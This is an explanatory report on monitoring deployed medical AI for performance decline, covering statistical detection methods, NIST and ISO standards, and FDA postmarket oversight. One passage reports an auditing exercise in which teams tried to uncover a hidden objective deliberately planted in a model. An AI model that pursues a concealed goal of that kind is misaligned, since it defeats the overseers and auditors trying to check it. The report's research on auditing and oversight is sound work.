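Halving the decline nearly quadruples the work. The last row is often the realistic one, because few hospitals know their starting sensitivity exactly.

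The deviation test starts from the assumption that performance is acceptable and looks for evidence against it, so a hospital that labels few cases is unlikely to detect a decline. With 20 diseased patients, the test has only a 37% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, and the hospital would usually pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence of sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues suggest that the test can demonstrate it. If a regulator wants proof that a model still works, the test should start from the assumption that performance has fallen too far and require the provider to reject it, which is harder to do with a small sample.

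Labelled samples also have to resemble the patients the model now serves. Kore and colleagues give an example much like this one. A hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, in line with its patients, and the model wrongly flags 8% of the men and 25% of the women, or 9.7% overall. Later, 90% of the patients are women. The true rate is now 23.3%, but the hospital still samples 90 men and 10 women, so its estimate stays at 9.7%. An input detector would have revealed the change in population, which may be the best argument for running one even where labels are available.

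Sometimes nobody chooses which patients end up in the labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference*, a statistical paper on evaluating classifiers with few labels, notes that people in high-income areas may be more likely to attend the appointments where doctors make a diagnosis.

The method in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to labelled patients from groups that are rarely labelled. If patients in one group have a 50% chance of being labelled and patients in another have a 10% chance, each labelled patient in the second group counts five times as much. The correction fails if an unrecorded factor determines who gets a label.

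Software can easily record how often users agree with a model when ground truth is unavailable, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement in a simulated deployment of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. Over ten sessions, agreement stayed flat at one trust and rose at the other. Readers at the second trust may have learned when to rely on the tools, or they may have stopped checking them, and the researchers could not tell which without ground truth.

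### Adding up small deviations

The tests so far compare one batch with another, which suits sudden changes. For gradual ones, engineers borrow the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) from factory quality control. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a study led from the US Food and Drug Administration, applied it to medical images. Each day, the software measures how far the images lie from the training data and updates a running total:

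new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's score − normal average − allowance).

The allowance, often half a standard deviation of the score, offsets ordinary fluctuation. The method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, often four standard deviations. A second total tracks falls in the score in the same way.

Suppose the score rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Each day then adds about half a standard deviation to the CUSUM total, which reaches the threshold after roughly eight days. A conventional chart tests each day separately and raises an alarm only if a score is more than three standard deviations from normal. It would have a 2.3% chance of detecting the shift on any one day, so detection would take about 44 days on average. However, the CUSUM chart raises more false alarms. If daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a two-sided CUSUM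 with these settings raises a false alarm about once every 168 days, compared with once every 370 days for the conventional chart.

In simulations with 100 images a day, Zamzmi and colleagues raised the share of wrongly oriented CT images from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM flagged the change after two days. The conventional chart flagged it on day 34, a few days after the change, but its readings then mostly returned to normal, which might have led staff to dismiss the alarm. When the researchers mixed children's X-rays into a stream of adults' X-rays, the CUSUM again flagged the change quickly, but it had raised false alarms beforehand. It could not identify the cause, because the same signal could have come from younger patients, another site or a new scanner.

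A hospital can also use the chart to track other measurements. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct degradation, describes a study that accumulated the maximum mean discrepancy over successive windows of COVID-19 audio recordings. If labels are available, the hospital can track the model's performance directly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested this in simulations and found few false alarms and little delay. In one dataset, sensitivity dropped rapidly after even a slight increase in the share of patients aged 80 or over.

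The method assumes that the normal average is correct and stays fixed, and that one day's score is little help in predicting the next. A winter influenza season violates the second assumption and can set off an alarm every year. The method mostly misses changes smaller than the allowance, because the total keeps falling back to zero. If engineers regularly recalculate the normal average from recent data, the average shifts along with a slow decline and hides it.

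### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models give a probability that each answer is correct. If a model is calibrated, answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, and the average probability across new cases is an estimate of the model's accuracy that doesn't require labels.

Suppose a model gives 600 X-rays a confidence of 95% and another 400 a confidence of 70%. Its estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. If harder images arrive and the split becomes 300 at 95% and 700 at 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%. This is an advantage over a drift detector, which would report a change but not whether it was for better or worse.

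Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust their predicted probabilities using labelled data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that a single adjustment for all classes can fail when one class is rare, because models are often too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately and can estimate sensitivity as well as accuracy. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly involving changes in how images were acquired, it reduced estimation error in real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods.

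Sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. For example, suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients and gives each a 60% probability of disease, so about 30 of them should have it. It gives each of the other 950 a probability of 2%, which implies 19 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is 30 ÷ 49, or 61%. If the true probability among the unflagged patients is 4%, the model has missed 38 cases and its sensitivity is only 44%. An error of two percentage points in the low scores, which hardly anyone would look at, has made the sensitivity estimate 17 percentage points too high.

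A related method reweights old labelled cases to match the new mix of patients. If a model was right for 95% of outpatients and 85% of inpatients, and inpatients now make up 80% of cases, the method estimates an accuracy of 87%.

Both methods assume that there is no concept drift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which used confidence to estimate performance, lists this assumption alongside calibration and warns that the method may otherwise underestimate a change. In the X-ray example, suppose that because of a new disease, answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time. True accuracy falls to 76%, while the estimate remains 85%. Solozobov calls the problem circular because the estimate becomes unreliable in the conditions that make monitoring necessary.

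*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied one source of change at a time, although a new population and faulty data can arrive together. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that detecting a decline may be impossible when nobody has labels or knows what kind of shift has occurred. A regulator should therefore treat an accuracy figure estimated without labels as a forecast that depends on stated assumptions, and ask when it was last compared with labelled cases.

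### Why many checks produce false alarms

A hospital might monitor 14 findings, several age groups and two sites. If it runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real checks overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but repeating them raises it. Even a single one of these checks, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

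The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of the 20 may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5%, but it makes real declines harder to detect. To notice a fall from 90% to 80%, the hospital now needs 139 diseased patients instead of 69, or about 2,780 labelled patients at 5% prevalence. In the simulations in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated tests without a correction had a false alarm rate far above the intended 5%, while schemes based on the CUSUM stayed close to it.

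Some recent studies still don't correct for running many charts at once. Luis and colleagues ran a separate CUSUM chart for each combination of finding, tool and direction of change, with a false-alarm chance of about 5% per chart. Four charts signalled a change, including one for too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. The researchers acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, forty charts would produce two false signals on average.

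Even correct alarms take up staff time. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) used control charts to monitor software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. In six months, the charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 shifts in trend and one gradual drift, or about four signals a week. A radiotherapy department can perhaps investigate that many, but a hospital with 50 AI tools, each producing signals at the same rate, would have about 200 a week.

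### What a monitoring plan should state

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Even when a plan exists, it can be too weak to find anything. The calculations above suggest that a regulator should ask for four numbers, which any provider with properly designed monitoring will already have.

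The most important detail of a monitoring plan is the smallest decline it can reliably detect. For example, a hospital might state that its plan has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which a regulator can check against the number of labelled cases. A commitment to review performance quarterly does not provide this information. If doctors would consider a fall to 85% dangerous, the hospital's plan is inadequate however often it is carried out.

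The time it takes to detect a decline is much easier to judge in extra missed patients than in weeks. A hospital that labels 200 randomly chosen patients a week, 5% of whom have the disease, collects ten cases of the disease a week and needs about seven weeks to reach the required 69. If those 200 are a tenth of its patients, roughly 690 people with the disease will have passed through by then, and the model will have missed about 69 more of them than it would have before the decline.

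The plan should give the same figures for each important group of patients. If people over 80 make up a tenth of this hospital's patients and have the disease equally often, the hospital collects one useful case a week from them and needs 69 weeks to collect enough. After six months it could reliably detect only a drop from 90% to roughly 73%. The hospital can deliberately label more X-rays from older patients, or state that it is not effectively monitoring this group. A regulator should want this in writing, because an overall figure would hide the gap.

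The provider should estimate the total number of false alarms to expect across every finding, group and repetition in the plan, since staff who receive too many will start to ignore them. It can do this by running all the checks on past data from a stable period. It can then insert known changes into the same data, as Kore and colleagues did, and measure how many the checks detect.

The provider must also keep the records. Luis and colleagues could report input and output monitoring for only one of their two trusts, because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. Under that limit, a hospital that took seven weeks to detect a decline would by then have lost some of the evidence.

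Label-free detectors can reduce the amount of labelling a hospital must do by signalling when more is needed. They cannot replace the labelled sample, so a sound plan has the hospital label some cases on a fixed schedule, even when the detectors raise no alarm.

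## What the NIST and ISO risk-management standards ask for

An organisation following the main risk-management standards must decide what to monitor, carry out the monitoring and keep records. The standards do not require a monitoring plan to state how small a decline it can detect, or how soon, and none of them specifies how well a system must work.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What a firm can show |
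|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023, voluntary, under revision | Managing AI risks in any organisation | Its own account of what it does |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023, current | Requirements for an AI management system | A certificate for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published February 2023 | Guidance on AI risk management | No certificate, because it contains only advice |
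| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Part 1 published 2021, Part 2 in 2023, a further draft in 2025 | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Test results for one model |

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs an activity.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the system's purpose and context, *measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *manage* covers the response to risks. Under each function, NIST briefly describes outcomes that a well-run organisation has in place. Organisations may choose among these outcomes, and NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist.

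| What a regulator wants to know | NIST outcome | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test it in realistic conditions? | Measure 2.3: performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | How similar, and by which measure |
| Does it still work? | Measure 2.4: the system and its components "are monitored when in production" | How often, and how small a decline to look for |
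| Has it got worse? | Measure 4.3: "measurable performance improvements or declines" are on record | Which decline requires action |
| Does it fail safely? | Measure 2.6: it "can fail safely", particularly beyond its knowledge limits | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Can someone stop it? | Manage 2.4: staff can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that strays from its intended use | The performance level at which they do so |
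| Does it recover? | Manage 4.1: monitoring plans include incident response and recovery | How quickly |

The outcomes in the left-hand column cover nearly everything in the broad definition of resilience, so a regulator could use them as a questionnaire. Michigan's committee gave a good example of Manage 2.4 when it paused the sepsis alerts within weeks. NIST also asks firms to document the risks they will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1) and to prepare for failures in high-risk systems they buy from others (Govern 6.2), which a firm could easily forget to do.

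Under NIST's Measure 2.6, the remaining risk should stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. A hospital that accepts 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients and one that accepts 20 can therefore both meet Measure 2.6.

NIST's companion Playbook is more specific. Its *Measure* chapter suggests comparing performance in use with the results from before release, testing whether inputs or outputs have shifted, and checking outputs against ground truth as it arrives. For safety, it recommends stress-testing the system under concept drift and heavy load, rehearsing the incident response, and recording how long the response takes. It also suggests logging the inputs whenever someone tries to use the system outside its valid range. A regulator would learn a lot from such records. But the Playbook leaves firms to define their own "acceptable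 limits". Its list of questions that firms can document includes how much drift is acceptable, but it doesn't propose an answer.

NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those instructions do not cover the monitoring outcomes, though NIST could rewrite the outcomes in the same revision. NIST has not yet published the new text and will update the Playbook later.

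NIST's status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists an April 2026 concept note for a version that is meant to direct operators of critical infrastructure to specific practices. A version for one sector could cover performance in more detail than a framework for everyone. The agency's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the infrastructure version as a concept note after an update in September 2026.

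### Certifying an organisation and measuring a model

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that organisations can be certified against. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems, according to Standards Australia's catalogue entry for *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. Other standards bodies have adopted it with little change. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024), is identical to the original. A European edition followed in 2026, although European bodies are writing separate standards for the EU AI Act.

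An outside body, not ISO, audits the organisation and issues the certificate. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* explains that the standard contains only the requirements and leaves certification arrangements to others. A firm may also follow the standard without seeking a certificate.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk-management guidance to AI. Organisations that follow it identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, then review them as circumstances change. A hospital, for example, would reassess an AI alarm before moving it to a ward with different patients, but would still choose its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

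The 24029 series is about the model. Part 1 surveys three kinds of methods. Statistical methods run a network on many altered inputs and count the errors. Empirical methods include field trials. Formal methods prove mathematically how a network behaves for every input in a defined range. Part 2 covers formal methods, and the 2025 draft with the German speech recogniser belongs to the same series.

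A simple model shows what a formal proof provides. Suppose it adds up three inputs with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and sends an alert if the score is 6 or more. If each input may be wrong by up to *ε*, the score can move by at most

*ε* × (|2| + |−1| + |0.5|) = 3.5*ε*.

With *ε* at 0.1, that is 0.35. A patient who scores 6.5 will trigger an alert despite any errors within that range, but a patient who scores 6.2 might not. For a neural network, software has to carry such bounds through every layer, which takes far more computation and often gives looser bounds.

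This evidence is stronger than a certificate in one respect, because it concerns a particular model and anyone with the model can check it. But it shows only whether the model's answers stay the same, not whether they are correct, so a network that labels every X-ray healthy would pass. The series does not set a pass mark, so the tester must decide how much robustness is enough.

NIST has started to measure models more directly. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. These grades would let a regulator compare models, but not the systems built around them.

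### From a monitoring clause to an auditor's file

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation. A NIST table that matches its framework to the final draft of the ISO standard pairs Measure 2.4 with this clause and with guidance on operation, monitoring and event logs. A guide from ISO 42001 Consultant, a consultant's website, lists six things the organisation must determine under the clause. A hospital with the hypothetical alarm from the first section might determine them as follows.

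| What the hospital must determine | Its answer | Record an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | Share of alarms that are right | Monitoring plan |
| How to get valid results | A doctor reviews 50 random alarms | Written method and review sheets |
| When to measure | Every month | Dated results |
| When to evaluate the results | Every quarter | Minutes of the meeting |
| Who is responsible | Head of clinical AI | Signed assignment of duties |
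| What evidence to keep | Results and alert logs for two years | The files themselves |

The dated results would show an auditor that nobody reviewed any alarms in March. The auditor could also trace one alert from the log to a doctor's verdict and then to the minutes. A careful auditor might question the method too. If 30% of alarms are right, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a review of alarms alone cannot find the patients the system missed.

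Suppose three hospitals use the alarm. At the first two, 5% of patients have the condition and only 30% of alarms are right. The first hospital had set a target of 60%, so it records a failure, investigates and documents a correction. The second had set a target of 25%, so it records a success. Both can keep their certificates. At the third hospital, 20% of patients have the condition and 67% of alarms are right, but it has the most trouble with its auditor because staff have lost the review sheets.

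The certificate therefore sets no minimum performance. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says the standard requires monitoring but "provides freedom to determine what exactly should be monitored and measured". This refers to the performance of the management system, which a firm might measure by the number of reviews it completed on time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements* names ISO/IEC 22989 as the document on which the standard formally relies. That document defines terms and does not set performance levels.

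A certificate is still a useful sign that records exist. Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*, a vendor's guide, lists more than 20 documents that a firm must write. One is the Statement of Applicability, in which the firm lists the standard's controls and justifies any it leaves out. A regulator should ask for that statement, check that the certificate covers the system being assessed, and request the target, the date the firm set it and the last year of results.

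### What practitioners told NIST

Organisations often struggle to work out the details these standards leave open. The best evidence is NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 study by Rao and colleagues. It draws on three workshops NIST held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one for 157 people from the agency's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives the total as more than 250.

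Two reviewers sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from the 87 papers into the study's six categories of monitoring. People mostly wanted better methods for measuring the aspects of functionality they had already identified, but they were often unsure what to monitor for compliance. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them.

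Participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and they wanted performance thresholds, which they called "deviation thresholds". NIST and ISO largely leave each organisation to set these numbers itself. If experienced practitioners do not know how to set them, a small clinic probably would not either.

Participants also raised the problem of drift. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and another asked how monitoring should work when a team intervenes quickly after each signal. If engineers adjust a model whenever its accuracy slips, the accuracy record can look stable even though conditions have changed a great deal. A regulator would need the record of adjustments as well as the accuracy record.

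The study also confirms that ground truth is scarce well beyond medicine. Text from a language model often has no reference answer to compare it with. Some measures also require long-term tracking, with extra logging throughout.

Logs are often scattered because the parts of a system run on different machines. For the hospital alarm, the laboratory's software might log a blood result, a server might log the risk score, and a nurse's phone might log the alert. If the three use different patient identifiers or their clocks are out of sync, nobody can reconstruct why an alert came late. The problem is worse in systems built from many AI agents, because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment.

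Several of the obstacles concern incentives and resources rather than technique. Participants said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it, that firms have few incentives to report incidents, and that some developers prefer to "move fast and break things" even where the consequences are serious. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. For example, computers record uptime automatically, but somebody has to pay a doctor to find out whether an alarm was right.

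These findings show which problems exist, but not how common they are. The researchers worked from notes rather than recordings, and stopped collecting papers in June 2025. They found many of the papers by following citations from a small initial set, so the collection may reflect the interests of the people who wrote those first papers.

NIST AI 800-4 documents problems but does not prescribe methods, so it contains no requirements that a firm could comply with or a regulator could enforce. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes the document's main contribution as identifying and organising the challenges and reporting experts' views. A regulator can use it to see where a firm's monitoring plan is likely to be weakest.

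More specific guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a meeting of more than 400 people about AI incidents (NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). The areas it lists for future work include updated incident-response guidelines, evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of duties between developers, deployers and users.

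### Who can see the monitoring data

A hospital that buys an AI-based alarm knows what happened to its patients. The supplier knows how it trained the model and when it changed the software, and a cloud company may hold the record of outages. Explaining a sudden rise in missed cases could require information from all three. One participant in the NIST workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring", and a paper in the review concluded that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information.

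Deployers sometimes do not know which AI systems their staff use. Staff may put work questions to an AI service through a personal account, which their employer cannot see. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central organisation observing their use. A participant added that such models are "impossible to retract", so a developer that found a fault could not withdraw every copy.

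An outside evaluator's findings also depend on how much it can see. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The objective was planted deliberately, which is different from drift, but the exercise suggests that a regulator who receives only a model's outputs may miss the cause of a problem.

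Firms have legitimate reasons to withhold some data, since a vendor may have promised its business customers confidentiality and details of a model can be trade secrets. Summaries offer a partial solution. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, reports broad patterns in how people use the company's models without exposing individual conversations. Its creators acknowledge that more privacy means less detail, and that the tool cannot determine for certain what a user intended. A regulator could ask for summaries routinely and demand individual records only in an investigation.

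Regulators still need the power to inspect a certified firm's records, because the certificate alone does not give them access to what the auditor saw. ISO/IEC 42001 includes guidance on external reporting and communicating incidents, but a voluntary standard cannot give a public authority the right to inspect a hospital's alert logs or a supplier's update history.

### Should standards set performance levels?

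Supporters of flexible standards argue that AI systems do too many different things to be held to the same performance levels. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable in a spam filter but alarming in software that calculates drug doses. Some systems are useful even if they work for only some inputs, provided users know which ones. NIST wrote its framework for organisations of every size and sector, so it could not realistically specify details such as how sensitive a sepsis alarm should be.

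This is a good argument against one number for all AI, but not against a number for sepsis alarms, which a medical regulator could set. Too much variety also causes problems. One workshop participant complained that each use calculated its metrics differently, which made it harder to build shared monitoring tools.

The other argument for flexibility is that technology changes quickly. Manheim and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, doubt that standards written today will be sufficient in a year. Heavy procedures can also slow the research that monitoring needs. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study, even though the study was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

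Test methods seem to become outdated quickly. A method designed for a chatbot that answers single questions may be of little use for an agent that works for hours with other software. Performance requirements become outdated more slowly because they depend largely on the people affected. For example, a new model does not increase the number of false alarms a nurse can answer in a shift.

Critics object that flexible standards let firms choose their own measures and check their own work. A workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Defenders can reply that the standards provide for independent checks. Measure 1.3 in the NIST framework calls for independent assessors, or for internal experts who did not build the system, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits. But independence does not help much if the target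 is too low. An entirely impartial auditor could still find nothing wrong at the hospital with the 25% target.

When a regulator sets a target, the measure tends to become less informative because people are under pressure to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If hospitals had to show that 60% of alarms were right, a supplier could raise the alert threshold until only obvious cases triggered an alarm, but the system would then miss more patients. The regulator would also need to set a minimum sensitivity.

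A regulator that does not yet know enough to choose a minimum could still require each deployer to submit its measures, targets and reasons before use, and its results afterwards. A hospital with a target of 25% would stand out beside one with a target of 60%, and would have to explain its choice. The hospitals would have to calculate the measure in the same way, and the regulator would need staff to read the submissions. After a few years, the regulator would have the evidence to set a minimum that hospitals had shown they could meet.

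## How the US Food and Drug Administration oversees AI medical devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker may sell a medical device in the United States, and it can order a dangerous device off the market. Unlike a voluntary standard, it can also oblige the maker to open its records for inspection. Software can count as a medical device, but some clinical software falls outside the rules, as Epic's sepsis alarm did. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) counts more than 1,600 AI devices with FDA authorisation.

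The FDA's system for monitoring devices after sale began with hardware such as stents and hip implants. A hip implant usually fails in one identifiable patient, while an AI device can get slightly worse for everyone.

### From market entry to recall

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no equivalent device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, and the FDA then creates a new device type with its own requirements. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

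Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that a 510(k) clearance does not require the maker to test the device prospectively on people. Many devices therefore start with little clinical evidence against which to compare their later performance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 authorised AI devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found a clinical performance study for 505. Another 218 had none, and information was missing for 180.

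After sale, the maker has several duties.

| Duty | What triggers it | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint handling | Someone complains that the device performed badly | Record the complaint, assess it and keep the file for FDA inspectors |
| Adverse-event report | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | Report to the FDA within 30 days, or within 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
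| Report of a correction or removal | The maker repairs or withdraws devices to reduce a risk to health | Report to the FDA within 10 working days |
| Recall | A device on the market is defective or breaks FDA rules | Correct or remove it, usually voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall |

Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but individual doctors do not have to. A recall can leave a product in place. For software, the maker may only have to install a corrected version.

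### Why a slow decline produces no event report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports about a remote heart rate monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but the fault could have killed someone if it had happened again. The reporting system handles obvious, dangerous faults like this one well.

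Suppose an image classifier's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, so that it misses 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100. A doctor who discovers a missed case cannot tell whether the device would also have missed it before the decline, and there is an even chance that it would have. Because the device was never perfect, each miss looks like an ordinary error, so there may be no malfunction to report even though misses have doubled.

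Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. This kind of error can be seen only across a group of patients, and the form covers only one.

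Useless devices are also hard to detect through reports. Doctors will probably ignore a triage tool that doesn't help them, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody then has a reason to file a report.

### What the reports and recalls contain

The same study collected 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k), covering 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the reports (63%). (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in its own breakdown the top four product types account for only 82%.) The study warns against concluding that these two products are bad, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and the database does not show how often people use each device.

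The reports also lack details that someone investigating drift would want first. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% give no date, compared with 22% for medical devices generally. Without a place or a date, a regulator cannot tell whether errors cluster in one hospital or began after an update. The categories can also mislead. Two reports are classified as deaths, but both state or suggest that the device was not responsible.

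Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem, since the maker has accepted that something needs fixing. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and lost or delayed functions caused 44. The recall came within a year of clearance in 79 cases (43%), about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

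Early recalls suggest that many of these faults were present at release, which would point to failures in testing more than in monitoring. But the data cannot rule out drift, because "diagnostic error" covers both mistakes in the original software and models that no longer suit their patients. The study also followed recently cleared devices only briefly, and it left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. If a maker noticed a decline and quietly retrained its model, that update would not be in the data.

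Both studies examined whether devices with weaker clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices and found a large difference in the raw figures.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold gap is much smaller after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a clinical study and 4.9% if there was none, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. One likely reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues accounted for whether the product included hardware.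 Products that combined hardware and software had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone, and hardware faults such as a bad cable have little to do with the quality of the model. Their statistical method is also designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero. Missing clinical evidence is a reason for a regulator to look more closely at a device, but neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

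The paper reports that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in either the FDA's event database or a collection of makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by name and may have missed some matches. Even so, someone watching only those two sources might have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

### Planning a change before making it

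Normally, a maker needs a new clearance if it changes a 510(k) device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a device whose design changes every few years. But the maker of a model that needs retraining twice a year would spend much of its time waiting for the FDA, and might decide not to retrain the model even when its performance is declining.

A predetermined change control plan avoids the wait. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The current final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and covers all three routes to market. It recommends that a plan contain:

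- a description of the modifications, specific enough for a reviewer to judge them;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the acceptance limits fixed in advance;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must not alter the device's intended use. A maker can plan to improve a tool that finds collapsed lungs, but can't use the plan to turn it into one that finds cancer. The guidance also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). EU law similarly allows for changes that a provider has planned in advance.

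### A retrained classifier that fails one test

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The FDA cleared it for two brands of scanner, and hospitals are now buying a third, whose images have sharper contrast. The company's authorised plan allows the company to retrain the model for new scanners.

According to the description, the update will add one brand of scanner but keep the same finding, patients and users. The impact assessment includes the risk that training the model on images from the new scanner could make it worse on images from the old ones. The protocol therefore requires tests on both kinds of image, using images that were not used in training and that three radiologists have labelled. For each type of scanner, the test set has 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 700 without.

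The limit is 85% for both sensitivity and specificity, and it applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is approximately

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the share the model got right and *n* is the number of images. The maker must therefore show that the true figure is probably above 85%, and a lucky result on a small sample won't be enough.

| Test | Correct | Lower end of interval | Outcome |
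|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new scanner | 276 of 300 (92%) | 88.9% | Pass |
| Specificity, new scanner | 630 of 700 (90%) | 87.8% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, existing scanners | 255 of 300 (85%) | 81.0% | Fail |
| Specificity, existing scanners | 637 of 700 (91%) | 88.9% | Pass |

The current version finds 276 of the 300 collapsed lungs on the existing scanners. The update would find 21 fewer, equal to 70 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with the condition.

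Under the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. Hospitals keep the current version, and the new scanner stays outside the declared operating conditions. The maker can retrain the model with more images from the existing scanners and try again, preferably on fresh test images, because repeated attempts on the same ones will eventually produce a pass by chance. Lowering the limit to 80% would require a new submission. Sending the retrained model only to hospitals with the new scanner would also require one, unless the plan provided for two versions.

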